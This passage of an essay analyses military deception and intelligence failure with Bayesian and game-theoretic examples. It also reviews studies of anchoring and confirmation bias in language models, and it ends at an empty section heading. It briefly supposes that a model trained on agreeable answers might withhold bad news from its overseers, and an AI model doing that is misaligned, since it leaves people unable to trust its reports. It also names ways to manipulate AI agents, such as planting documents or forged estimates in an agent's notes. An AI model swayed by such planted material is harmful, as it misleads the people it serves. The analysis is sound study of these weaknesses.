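Ordinary office procedure can do similar damage even when no one has a selfish motive. According to Heuer, policy-makers most want an interpretation within two or three days of an event, often before there is enough solid information, so the analyst has to rely on preconceptions. Once a judgment is in writing, both the analyst and the organisation have an interest in defending it.

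Receiving reports day by day makes it harder for analysts to notice that an earlier judgment was wrong. After the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, which American intelligence agencies had not foreseen, their analysts recalled hastily comparing each day's report with the previous day's. They had not systematically examined the accumulated evidence.

Suppose that an attack has a prior probability of 5 per cent, and that twenty independent daily reports are each 1.2 times as likely if it is coming. A single report raises the probability to about 6 per cent, a change that seems too small to mention, but all twenty together raise it to 67 per cent. An analyst who starts each morning from the published 5 per cent never gets above 6 per cent. An AI agent would make the same mistake if it started each day from a stored assessment that it did not update.

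An organisation can also fail to combine evidence because different offices hold it. In *Pearl Harbor*, her study of the Japanese attack of December 1941, Wohlstetter identified this as one cause of the surprise. Several American agencies each held some of the evidence, but nobody at the centre had put it together. Some of it was lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy kept some from circulating.

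Suppose four offices each put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, and each then receives an independent clue that is four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Each office raises its estimate to 31 per cent. If the offices report only what they consider more likely than not, the centre receives no warning, although the four clues together would justify an estimate of 97 per cent. This would happen without any errors of reasoning, rivalry or bureaucracy, so a team of AI agents that passed only firm conclusions to a coordinator would have the same weakness.

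Betts (1978) argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that major failures of warning come mostly from the psychology of leaders, and less from analysts missing relevant data. He also argues that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent them. If he is right, a better flow of reports would have helped less before Pearl Harbor than Wohlstetter's account might suggest.

A leader can also distort the reports he receives by punishing people who bring unwelcome warnings. Suppose he thinks an attack is 20 per cent likely, and his staff would see signs of it 80 per cent of the time if it were coming and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. If the staff report everything they see, hearing nothing should lower his estimate to about 5 per cent. If they are afraid and pass on only one warning in four, silence is much weaker evidence, and his estimate should fall only to about 17 per cent. A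 leader who treats that silence as if his staff were reporting everything can be surprised even if the enemy plants no false evidence. A model rewarded in training for agreeable answers might withhold bad news from a human staff in much the same way.

It is hard to tell how much each of these causes contributes. Jervis warns that states are not individuals and that applying psychological findings to organisations requires great care. Ronald Sherwin, in the volume by Daniel and colleagues, applied four theories of organisation to strategic deception. Each suggested factors that might matter, but all four required more detailed data than the history of deception provides.

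### Overload and slow change

Every staff has to ignore most of what it receives. *Command Dysfunction* (Dahl, 1996), a US Air Force officer's thesis on disrupting enemy commanders, lists several ways people cope with too much information. One is to test every option on a single factor and drop those that fail before considering anything else. Suppose a staff trying to predict where the enemy will land first rules out all beaches beyond the range of the enemy's fighters. The enemy then only has to make that range seem too short to reach the real beach, and the staff will rule out that beach without examining the other evidence about it.

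Limited attention also complicates Jones's advice to open more channels. Heuer reports experiments in which additional information generally made people more confident but not more accurate, because they fitted it into the view they already held. For a busy staff, more channels may mainly add confidence. An AI system can read much more than a staff can, but it still has a limit. If a program selects which documents the system reads, a deceiver can try to influence what the program selects.

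The standard example of a change too slow to notice is the radar jamming before the Channel breakout of February 1942. The German warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* were at Brest, in western France, and had to pass the British coastal radar stations to reach the North Sea. Heavy jamming that began just as they sailed would have warned the British. According to the US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a manual on battlefield deception, General Wolfgang Martini of the Luftwaffe had the stations jammed at the same time every day until the operators blamed the atmosphere. According to the Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR*, the Germans instead raised the noise gradually over three days.

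The two versions suggest different weaknesses. If the jamming came at the same hour and strength every day, the operators faced the crying-wolf problem, which a flawless reasoner would face too. If the noise grew gradually, they may have erred by comparing each day with the one before.

Suppose the noise level is normally 100, and an operator raises the alarm when it is more than 10 above the level he compares it with. The enemy increases the noise by 3 a day.

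| Day | Noise | Rise since the previous day | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 112 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 130 | 3 | 30 |
| 20 | 160 | 3 | 60 |

An operator who compares each day's noise with the previous day's never raises the alarm, even when the noise is 60 per cent above normal. An operator who compares it with the level on day 0 raises the alarm on day 4. Comparing it with the average of the previous seven days would also work here, because that average is four days behind when the noise rises steadily, which makes a gap of 12. But the enemy could then add only 2 a day, which would keep the gap at 8 and avoid the alarm.

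An automatic alarm that keeps re-estimating the normal noise level from a moving average of recent data can miss a slow enough rise, just as human operators can, however often it takes a measurement. A fixed baseline eventually catches every steady rise, but it also raises false alarms when the noise changes for innocent reasons, such as the season. The finding therefore carries over to machines that use a moving average, because it depends on what new readings are compared with and not on tiredness or boredom.

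The jamming was only part of the reason the ships got through. In its account of that morning, the RAF mentions low cloud and poor visibility, which kept air patrols from seeing them. A new radar at Swingate, on the cliffs above Dover, had a good signal and tracked the ships moving north-east at 25 knots, but the operators at first misread them as air-sea rescue aircraft.

### Where bias and good reasoning overlap

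Jervis thinks scholars are too quick to call people irrational for fitting evidence to their beliefs. No theory accounts for every fact, and someone who revised a well-supported view after each awkward report would make no progress. Scientists have to explain away small discrepancies all the time, and usually they lose nothing by it. An exception came in 1795, when the astronomer Lalande found that a star had apparently shifted its position. He crossed out his first observation, put a question mark beside the second, and so missed a chance to discover Neptune. Jervis adds that statesmen have a further reason to doubt contrary evidence, since another state may be trying to deceive them.

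Jervis also compares Winston Churchill with Neville Chamberlain. Both men fitted each ambiguous Nazi action into what they already believed. Churchill turned out to be right, but his methods were basically the same. Diagnosing bias from famous failures therefore has the problem that Heuer found in Ben-Zvi's study, which left out cases where the same habit did no harm. Even so, Jervis concludes that decision-makers err more often by clinging to an established view than by giving it up too easily.

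Doubt about sources can make sound reasoning look like confirmation bias. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can see the same evidence, reason correctly and still move further apart. Suppose two officers each think there is a 50 per cent chance that a landing will be in Normandy, and then receive an agent's report that names it. An honest agent would be right 90 per cent of the time, and one under enemy control would be wrong 90 per cent of the time. The first officer is 90 per cent sure that the agent is honest, so his estimate rises to 82 per cent. The second thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance of this, so his estimate falls to 26 per cent. An observer who didn't know what they thought of the agent might accuse either man of twisting the evidence.

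Anchoring may also be reasonable because thinking takes time, as Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues argued in *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018). Psychologists call such accounts resource-rational, meaning that they judge a method of reasoning by both its accuracy and the time or other resources it uses. Suppose a first guess is 40 points from the right answer, and each round of thought halves the remaining error. The first four rounds remove 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If a round is worth the time only when it removes at least 4 points of error, it is best to stop after three, with the estimate still 5 points off in the direction of the first guess.

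On this account, anchoring should shrink when people have more time or more at stake, and an AI system with limited computing power could show it for the same reason that people do. An unpublished experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, which Heuer cites, fits the account less well. They showed people that they were anchored and urged them to correct for it on new questions, but the bias persisted. The participants may have been unable to do better by trying harder, although neither the feedback nor the urging would have made the extra thinking easier.

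## Can an opponent who expects deception still be deceived?

The officer in the Calais example asked how likely the camp near Dover was under each plan, but did not consider that the enemy had chosen what he would see. A wary officer knows this, and knows that the enemy has tried to predict his reaction. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, where each side's best choice depends on what the other chooses. Its usual solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only his own.

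### Messages between enemies

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. Sending a report, true or false, has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and economists call such messages cheap talk. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. Suppose a front-line commander always wants somewhat more reserves than headquarters would choose to send. Headquarters would discount any exact figure as inflated, but it might believe a vague report such as "quiet" or "hard pressed".

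Messages can carry more information when the two sides' interests are closer. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, explains that when interests are far enough apart, the only equilibrium is "babbling", in which the messages reveal nothing and the receiver ignores them. The extreme case is pure enemies, where one side loses whatever the other gains.

Some invented numbers for the Normandy decision show why. The table gives the Allies' gain, which is also the Germans' loss. The Allies gain more from landing at an undefended Calais than at an undefended Normandy because Calais is closer to both England and Germany.

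| | Germans guard Calais | Germans guard Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies land at Calais | 0 | 3 |
| Allies land at Normandy | 2 | 0 |

Without messages, either side could exploit a predictable choice by the other. In equilibrium the Allies choose Normandy 60 per cent of the time and the Germans guard Calais 60 per cent of the time. The Germans then lose 1.2 on average whichever place they guard. They guard the wrong place 52 per cent of the time, and the most common outcome, at 36 per cent, is a landing at Normandy while they guard Calais. The result of June 1944 could therefore have happened without any deception.

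Now suppose the Allies can put up a dummy camp opposite Calais for free, and seeing it raises the Germans' estimate of the probability of a Calais landing from 40 to 60 per cent. The Germans would guard Calais, because their expected loss would be 0.8, compared with 1.8 if they guarded Normandy. But then the Allies would always put up the camp and land at Normandy, and the camp would no longer be evidence for Calais. If the Germans instead took the camp as a sign of Normandy, the Allies would put it up and land at Calais. Any interpretation that affects what the Germans do gives the Allies a reason to make it false. Two fully rational enemies would therefore do no better or worse with the camp than without it.

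This argument does not apply to signals that require the sender to sacrifice something. A strong state in a crisis normally has to send such a signal to prove its strength. However, Slantchev (2010) points out in *Feigning Weakness* that if war breaks out, a strong state benefits from an opponent who thinks it is weak. In his model of crisis bargaining, a strong state may therefore feign weakness, even though showing its strength could have won it a better deal. If most states that look weak really are weak, the opponent can reasonably conclude that this one probably is too, and will sometimes be deceived.

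### Crawford's model of the Normandy deception

In real wars, commanders often act on false messages from their enemies. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) uses the Normandy cover plan as his example and drops the assumption that everyone is fully rational. He tries to explain why the Germans would believe an easily faked message from an enemy, and why the Allies, if they expected the Germans to believe it, did not feint at Normandy and invade at Calais, the more valuable target.

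His model draws each side from a population of naive and sophisticated players. Naive players start from the literal meaning of a message and think only a few steps beyond it. Some naive targets believe the message, while others expect a lie and assume the opposite. Some naive planners lie because they expect to be believed, and others tell the truth because they expect disbelief. Sophisticated players know how common each kind of player is and choose the best response to the whole mixture, including other sophisticated players.

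Crawford's lecture illustrates the naive kinds with a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the terrible Huarong Road. Kongming, who is pursuing him, waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and walks into the ambush. He expected deception, but Kongming could predict how he would respond.

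Mixing sophisticated and naive players changes the game. Suppose, as in the table, that 30 per cent of the players on each side are sophisticated. The rest are naive. Among all planners, 40 per cent lie and 30 per cent tell the truth as a double bluff. Among all targets, 40 per cent believe the message and 30 per cent assume the opposite. Both kinds of naive planner land at Calais, the bigger prize, because each is sure that his trick will work.

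A sophisticated target who sees a camp opposite Calais could be facing a double bluffer, who will land there, or a sophisticated planner, who will land at Normandy. Each type makes up 30 per cent of all planners, so the two are equally likely. The target's expected loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1 if he guards Calais and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 if he guards Normandy, so he guards Calais. He also guards Calais if the message points to Normandy, because that message comes from a liar who will land at Calais.

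A sophisticated planner can work all this out. If he feints at Calais and lands at Normandy, he gains 2 against both believers and sophisticated targets, for an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If he feints at Normandy and lands at Calais, he gains 3 but only against believers, for an average of 1.2. The other two combinations of message and landing are no better than that, so he feints at Calais and lands at Normandy, as the Allies did. Crawford finds no sensible equilibrium in which sophisticated planners land at Calais, where the possible gain is larger.

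The sophisticated planner therefore always beats the sophisticated target. In his lecture, Crawford puts "deceived" in quotation marks when he writes that such a target may let himself be deceived. The abstract of the 2003 paper describes some cases in which rational players exploit naive ones "but are not themselves fooled". Both descriptions fit this example. Seeing the camp raised the target's estimate of the likelihood of Normandy from 30 to 50 per cent, which moved him towards the truth. He guards Calais because there are enough naive planners to make that the better choice, and he would have done the same without the camp.

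| Kind of target | Average loss against this mixture of planners |
|---|---|
| Believes the message | 1.8 |
| Assumes the opposite | 0.9 |
| Sophisticated | 0.6 |

The sophisticated target loses 0.6, which is less than the others lose and half the 1.2 he would lose if everyone were sophisticated. But this pattern lasts only while enough planners are naive. If more than 60 per cent of the planners who feint at Calais were sophisticated, the target should guard Normandy, and the planners would then change their strategy. Crawford shows that when sophisticated players are common on both sides, the outcome is the same as in the game without messages.

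Some laboratory evidence suggests that people are naive in this way. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, and the sender did best if the receiver chose a higher one. When the sender's ideal was two higher, the only equilibrium was babbling, in which the message carries no information, so the receiver should have ignored it and chosen 3. But senders were more truthful and receivers more credulous than the equilibrium predicts.

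Crawford expects this to matter most in new situations, because players can learn an equilibrium if they repeat the same game often enough. A poker program gets that practice, but a language-model agent that finds a planted document in an unfamiliar task may be more like the people in the experiment.

### Right on average and wrong on the day

A target who knows how often the enemy sends each signal under each plan has some protection, whether or not the two sides are in equilibrium. Suppose he thinks the enemy is 80 per cent likely to be bound for Calais. He also knows that a camp appears near Dover 60 per cent of the time when the enemy is bound for Calais and 20 per cent of the time when it is bound for Normandy. The camp's likelihood ratio is therefore 3, as before. The table shows what would happen over 100 such occasions.

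| | Camp | No camp |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy bound for Calais | 48 | 32 |
| Enemy bound for Normandy | 4 | 16 |
| Target's probability of Calais | 92% | 67% |

The average of his posterior probabilities, weighted by how often he reaches each, is 0.52 × 92.3 + 0.48 × 66.7 = 80 per cent, exactly his prior. This holds for any set of signals, as long as his prior and the rates he uses are correct. If he expected tomorrow's signal to raise his probability of Calais on average, he should already have raised it. Signals that he understands also cannot move him away from the truth on average. When the enemy is actually bound for Normandy, for example, his probability of Calais falls on average from 80 to about 72 per cent.

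But on 4 of the 100 occasions, the enemy lands at Normandy while the target is 92 per cent sure of Calais. The target has made no mistake, since someone who is 92 per cent sure should be wrong about one time in twelve. His estimates are accurate on average, but that doesn't help him if one of those four occasions is the invasion that decides the war.

The target loses this protection if he has the rates wrong. Suppose the enemy puts up the camp every time it is bound for Normandy. The camp then appears on 68 occasions, and the enemy is bound for Calais on only 48 of them, or 71 per cent. The target still puts the chance of Calais at 92 per cent whenever he sees the camp, and his average belief in Calais rises to 84 per cent. He has calculated correctly from a wrong model of the enemy. Experimenters can check whether a language model's average estimates shift in the same way.

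### Persuading a target who knows the rule

A deceiver wants to influence what the opponent does, and can sometimes do so even if the opponent's average belief is fixed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can often benefit in this way even when the receiver reasons perfectly and knows what the sender wants. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor gets a judge to convict 60 per cent of defendants, although both know that only 30 per cent are guilty.

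The same numbers apply to a military case. A planner wants the enemy to send its reserves to the north coast, because the main battle will be in the south. There is a 30 per cent chance that a real raiding force is gathering in the north. The enemy staff will send the reserves if it thinks a real force there is at least 50 per cent likely.

Suppose the planner can commit himself in advance to a rule that the enemy knows. If the force is real, he always lets signs of it appear. If there is no force, he fakes the signs three times in seven. Over 100 occasions this gives:

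| | Signs | No signs |
|---|---|---|
| Real force | 30 | 0 |
| No force | 30 | 40 |

When the staff sees the signs, there is a 50 per cent chance that the force is real, which is just enough to make it send the reserves north. The reserves go on 60 occasions, compared with 30 if the planner always revealed the truth and none if he revealed nothing. The staff's average belief is still 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 per cent. The planner gains because he loses nothing on the 40 occasions without signs. The staff is then certain that there is no force, but at 30 per cent it wouldn't have sent the reserves anyway.

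In this example, the planner can move the reserves on at most 60 per cent of occasions, which is the prior (0.3) divided by the staff's threshold for action (0.5). If the staff insisted on 75 per cent confidence, the maximum would fall to 40 per cent, and at 90 per cent confidence it would be 33 per cent. A higher threshold protects the staff from fakes but makes it slower to react to ambiguous signs of a real force.

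A staff that could divide its reserves in proportion to its belief would be safer still. It would send half of them on 60 occasions and none on the other 40, an average of 30 per cent, which the planner could have achieved by revealing nothing. This is a special case of Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that the sender gains nothing when his payoff is concave in the receiver's beliefs (its graph is a straight line or bends downwards). Not every army can hedge like this. In Reese's example of the two valleys, Purple could stop the advance only by concentrating its forces.

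The planner fakes the signs on 30 occasions and deceives a perfectly reasoning target every time. A success rate as high as the 94 per cent in Whaley's enlarged collection is therefore possible even if no target reasons poorly.

### Why commitment is rare in war

The planner will be tempted to break his rule, because on the 40 occasions when there is no force and the rule tells him to show nothing, he would do better by faking the signs. If the staff expects him to cheat, it will expect signs whether or not there is a force. The signs then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the staff's belief stays at 30 per cent and the reserves never move.

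Kamenica and Gentzkow describe settings where commitment is realistic. The law requires American prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before it begins. The sender can conceal results without changing the outcome, as long as the receiver can verify what the sender does report. A wartime deceiver, however, forges evidence and keeps his rule secret, and no court enforces it.

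Physical limits can sometimes replace a promise. If the planner had only enough dummy equipment to fake the signs three times in seven, and the enemy knew it, the enemy would have to treat the signs as if the planner had committed to that limit. But an enemy will seldom know this so precisely. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with such a receiver can give the sender more than commitment does. In the example, if the planner got the reserves to move more than 60 per cent of the time in the long run, the enemy staff must have a wrong prior or a wrong idea of his methods.

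### Saving a source for high stakes

Reputation can also make a deceiver's messages credible, at least for a while. Crawford's lecture mentions Sobel's 1985 model, in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. Friends always tell the truth, and enemies do too until a lie would be valuable enough.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied when to use an asset that can surprise an opponent, such as a double agent, a broken code, a new weapon or a routine that one can suddenly change. Using the asset may reveal it, so its owner may want to save it for a more important occasion. Axelrod proves that the best policy in his model is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold and then use the asset.

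He illustrates this with a dice game. His figures match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop after any roll and collect $3 per point on the die.

| Stop at the first roll of at least | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 |
| 6 | –$3.00 |

A player does best by stopping at a three or better. Holding out for a six means spending more on rolls than the six is worth. Similarly, a spymaster who saves a double agent for the perfect occasion may lose the agent before it comes.

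The threshold depends on how often important occasions arise and on the risk of losing the asset between them. Important occasions are rare in peacetime, so if the risk is constant from year to year, the asset is more likely to be lost before the next one. Axelrod notes that this is a reason to use an asset in peacetime for lesser aims, such as influencing the other side's defence spending. The asset also has to be relevant to what is at stake. A double agent who reports on tanks is of little use in an air battle, however important the battle is.

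These are mostly facts about the deceiver's situation and would be the same whether the target was a person or a machine. The target's mind matters in two ways. The deceiver expects the target to keep trusting the asset until its use exposes it, and to trust it less afterward. The model also takes the stakes as given and unaffected by the deceiver's choice to use the asset.

The target's continued trust is the more doubtful assumption, because a target who understood the strategy would be most suspicious when the stakes were highest. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote that when the stakes are high enough, it can seem that nothing should be trusted, but Axelrod replies that something has to be trusted even then.

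A calculation supports Axelrod, up to a point. Suppose the target thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy controls one of his agents. If a controlled agent would tell the truth in all small matters, a hundred accurate reports are just as likely from him as from an honest agent, so the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. On the eve of the invasion the agent names Calais. An honest agent would certainly name Calais if that were the plan, and would name it by mistake 5 per cent of the time if the plan were Normandy. A controlled agent would always name the wrong place. The chance of receiving this report is then

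- if the plan is Calais: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90
- if the plan is Normandy: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

The likelihood ratio is about 6, so a rational target should still give the report considerable weight, and would be misled if the agent were controlled. If the chance of control were 50 per cent, the ratio would be about 0.95 and the report would be almost worthless. Saving an asset can therefore work against a rational target as long as most sources like it are honest. If Masterman was right that the British ran the German spy network in wartime Britain, most sources there were not honest, and German officers who trusted their agents had badly underestimated the share under enemy control.

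Axelrod warns that leaders may be too confident that they can predict an opponent just when the stakes become large. An opponent's behavior in minor events is a poor guide if he has been saving his deception for a major one. A machine that learned which sources to trust from routine reports could make the same mistake. Axelrod also argues that better observation may create more opportunities for deception, perhaps because an enemy who can watch a routine closely will come to rely on it.

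A deceiver who sends free messages to an enemy whose interests are entirely opposed to his needs naive players, or at least a target with a wrong idea of how he chooses his signals. He does not need them if he can commit himself to a rule, if he has an asset of a kind that is usually honest, or if he can accept the disadvantages of hiding his strength among states that really are weak. An AI system could be naive in this sense without having any human bias. Even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly, it would be naive if it assumed that 10 per cent of its sources were under enemy control when the true figure was 90 per cent.

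## Do language models show anchoring, confirmation and order effects?

Language models may also have some human biases, in which case some of the findings that depend on human psychology would apply to them. Experimenters can test this by running a model thousands of times and changing one detail of the prompt (the text it receives).

The measurements can still mislead. People seldom mention a number or a claim at random, so a model that takes account of it may be interpreting the prompt sensibly. Models are also trained on text about classic psychology experiments, so a test that resembles one may measure what the model has learned about psychology. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) used a conformity test in which scripted participants all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group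 when the prompt presented the question as a routine task, but followed it 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment.

### Anchoring on random numbers

In the best-known anchoring experiment, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent for those who saw 10 and 45 per cent for those who saw 65. Researchers often summarise such results with an anchoring index, the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. Here it is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors.

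Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the experiment on six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. He calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0 to 100 per cent, which reveals shifts too small to change the most likely answer. He used similar questions about other groups of countries and left the African question out of his totals because the models might have seen it in training. The median shift across the six models was about 7 percentage points, an index of 0.13. Most shifts were towards the anchor, though Llama-2-7B sometimes moved the other way. All six models are old and weak by current standards.

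Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a stricter control in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. Each prompt opened with a sentence about a slot machine that showed a high or a low number, followed by a factual question with nine possible answers. The number was irrelevant to the question, so it would not have changed a flawless reasoner's estimate. In the control prompts, a string of Xs replaced the number. Low numbers lowered the estimates and high numbers raised them in all four models tested. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, the low number lowered the average estimate by 14 per cent of the range of answers, and the high number raised it by 20 per cent. The shifts in the two Llama models were between 2 and 6 per cent.

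To find the cause inside the networks, the researchers also ranked the connections between each network's components by how much they helped the anchor's answer compete with the correct one. About two thirds of the top-ranked connections were the same for high and low anchors, and the connections found with one kind of anchor accounted for almost all of the effect of the other. Each model therefore seems to process both kinds of anchor through largely the same pathway. This pathway was in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models.

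Further training can change which connections matter. With low anchors, the top 5 per cent of connections in the basic Qwen model accounted for 92 per cent of the anchoring effect in that model, but the top 5 per cent from the instruction-trained version accounted for only 29 per cent of the effect in the basic model. A repair aimed at particular connections might therefore stop working after the developer retrains the model.

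These models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so their anchoring does not require a chain of thought that stops adjusting too early. At least on the surface, it therefore differs from human anchoring as the resource-rational account explains it.

### When a number deserves weight

Owusu and colleagues also describe Owusu and Feldman's earlier finding that a model's resistance to anchors depends more on its confidence than on its accuracy. A model can therefore resist an anchor when it is confident but wrong, or give way when it is accurate but less confident.

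Confidence should determine how much weight a real report gets. Suppose an agent estimates that a garrison has 10,000 men, and an independent report with a typical error of 4,000 gives a figure of 16,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its squared typical error.

| Typical error of the agent's own estimate | Weight the report deserves | Combined estimate |
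|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | about 10,350 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 13,000 |
| 16,000 | 94% | about 15,650 |

A perfect reasoner's anchoring index would equal the weight in the middle column. A high index therefore indicates bias only if the model gave the number more weight than it should have. It should have given the slot machine's number no weight, however uncertain its own estimate was.

Bose found that gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, but an index between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities, for which it could have no information. The figure for people is about 0.49. Bose first described the result as mechanical anchoring, but now gives equal weight to the explanation that it is rational to use the only number available. Distinguishing the two explanations would require questions about which the model has partial information.

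The newest models mostly show no detectable anchoring on factual questions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in November 2026. Each anchor was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed it to either a random-number generator or a reliable reference source.

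Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because the models could answer so many of the questions correctly. The random numbers had only small average effects on GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5 showed no significant anchoring in the formal test. The anchoring index was about 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B, close to Bose's result, but about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

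Larger models also tended to be less susceptible to other biases in *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tested 45 models for eight biases using scenarios written by psychologists. Average susceptibility ranged from 18 to 57 per cent.

A deceiver who supplies the first figure could have a large influence even on a model that ignores anchors when it knows the answer. Commanders ask about things like the size of a garrison or the date of an attack, which no model can have learned in training. Such questions are closer to Bose's invented commodities than to general knowledge. The influence would be structural if the model gave the figure the weight it deserved, and would depend on a bias only if the model gave it too much weight.

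### Anchors that affect decisions

In a negotiation, the anchor comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over 161 products from an online marketplace. In some runs they told the seller to open with a price above its target, and in some of those they also told the buyer about the tactic. The table shows the average agreed price, converted to a scale where 0 per cent is the buyer's target and 100 per cent is the seller's.

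| Model playing both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

Opening high helped the seller in every case, and telling the buyer about the tactic reduced the buyer's loss by between about a sixth and a half. However, an asking price is also evidence of what the seller might accept, and a seller told to open high may have bargained harder throughout. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the seller's gain came from anchoring.

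The researchers then gave the buyer's role to o1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Both were less affected by the high opening price.

Anchors can also come from a system's own records. Companies now use models as judges to score other models' output, and an earlier score may stay in the prompt when a judge looks at a text again. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4.

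Scores fell in seven of the eight models, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B.

In a close study of one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave lower scores whenever the prompt contained an earlier score, and it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. This may not be anchoring in the usual sense, because the model may have been responding to the sign that someone had already rejected the text. On a summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

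The same researchers had GPT-4.1 classify real marketing messages that an older program had already sorted into three categories, and compared its answers with human labels. Of the messages the program had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 labelled 22 per cent correctly when it did not see the program's label and 11 per cent when it did.

Giving the old label some weight would have been reasonable, because the program had been right about half the time. If its mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong categories, it would be twice as likely to give a label when that label was correct as when either alternative was, a likelihood ratio of 2. But the model had no information about the program's record, and no one had told it that the earlier scores in the other experiment were random. A model that treats its own files as reliable will treat a forged assessment as genuine.

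Reasoning did not reliably help. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still lowered its scores by 0.27 points on average. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to analyse one text step by step, the drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63. Telling it to ignore earlier scores left the drop at 0.46. However, a similar instruction removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages that the older program had labelled correctly.

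The finding most likely to apply to AI opponents is that stored judgments persist after the evidence for them is gone, which would make an agent's notes a good place to plant a false estimate.

### Looking for evidence that fits

Confirmation bias covers several habits, and experiments on language models have examined some of them separately. One is testing a belief only in ways that are likely to support it. The standard task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, is to find the hidden rule that three numbers, such as 2-4-6, obey. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" may try 8-10-12 and be told that it fits. If the real rule is "any three increasing numbers", only a test that breaks the guessed rule, such as 1-2-3, will reveal the mistake.

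In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to 45 turns of this game. The researchers wrote new sets of rules and starting numbers, so remembering the answer to Wason's puzzle would not have been enough. Three of the models could run with or without written reasoning.

| Model | Found the rule: no reasoning | Found the rule: reasoning | Tests that broke the current guess: no reasoning | Tests that broke the current guess: reasoning |
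|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

Reasoning made the models more successful but less likely to test cases that broke their current guesses, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from thinking of better rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful model, found 73 per cent of the rules, and about 40 per cent of its tests broke its current guess. Among the models that reasoned, instructions to consider opposites or alternative rules raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent.

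Looking for supporting cases can reveal that a guess is wrong when the real rule is narrower than the guess, because a case that fits the guess may break the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly chose broad rules, which penalise this strategy. A fair test of an intelligence agent would include both broad and narrow rules, in roughly the proportions found in its work.

A deceiver could exploit one-sided searching with little effort. Suppose an agent thinks the landing will be at Calais and has time for one check. It will find decoys if it looks near Dover, where it expects a camp, but it may find the real fleet if it looks at the ports opposite Normandy. An enemy who knows that the agent will look near Dover needs decoys only there. Heuer's claim that leaks do little harm would then apply to the agent, because it would seldom look where a leak might be.

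### Reading evidence and defending an answer

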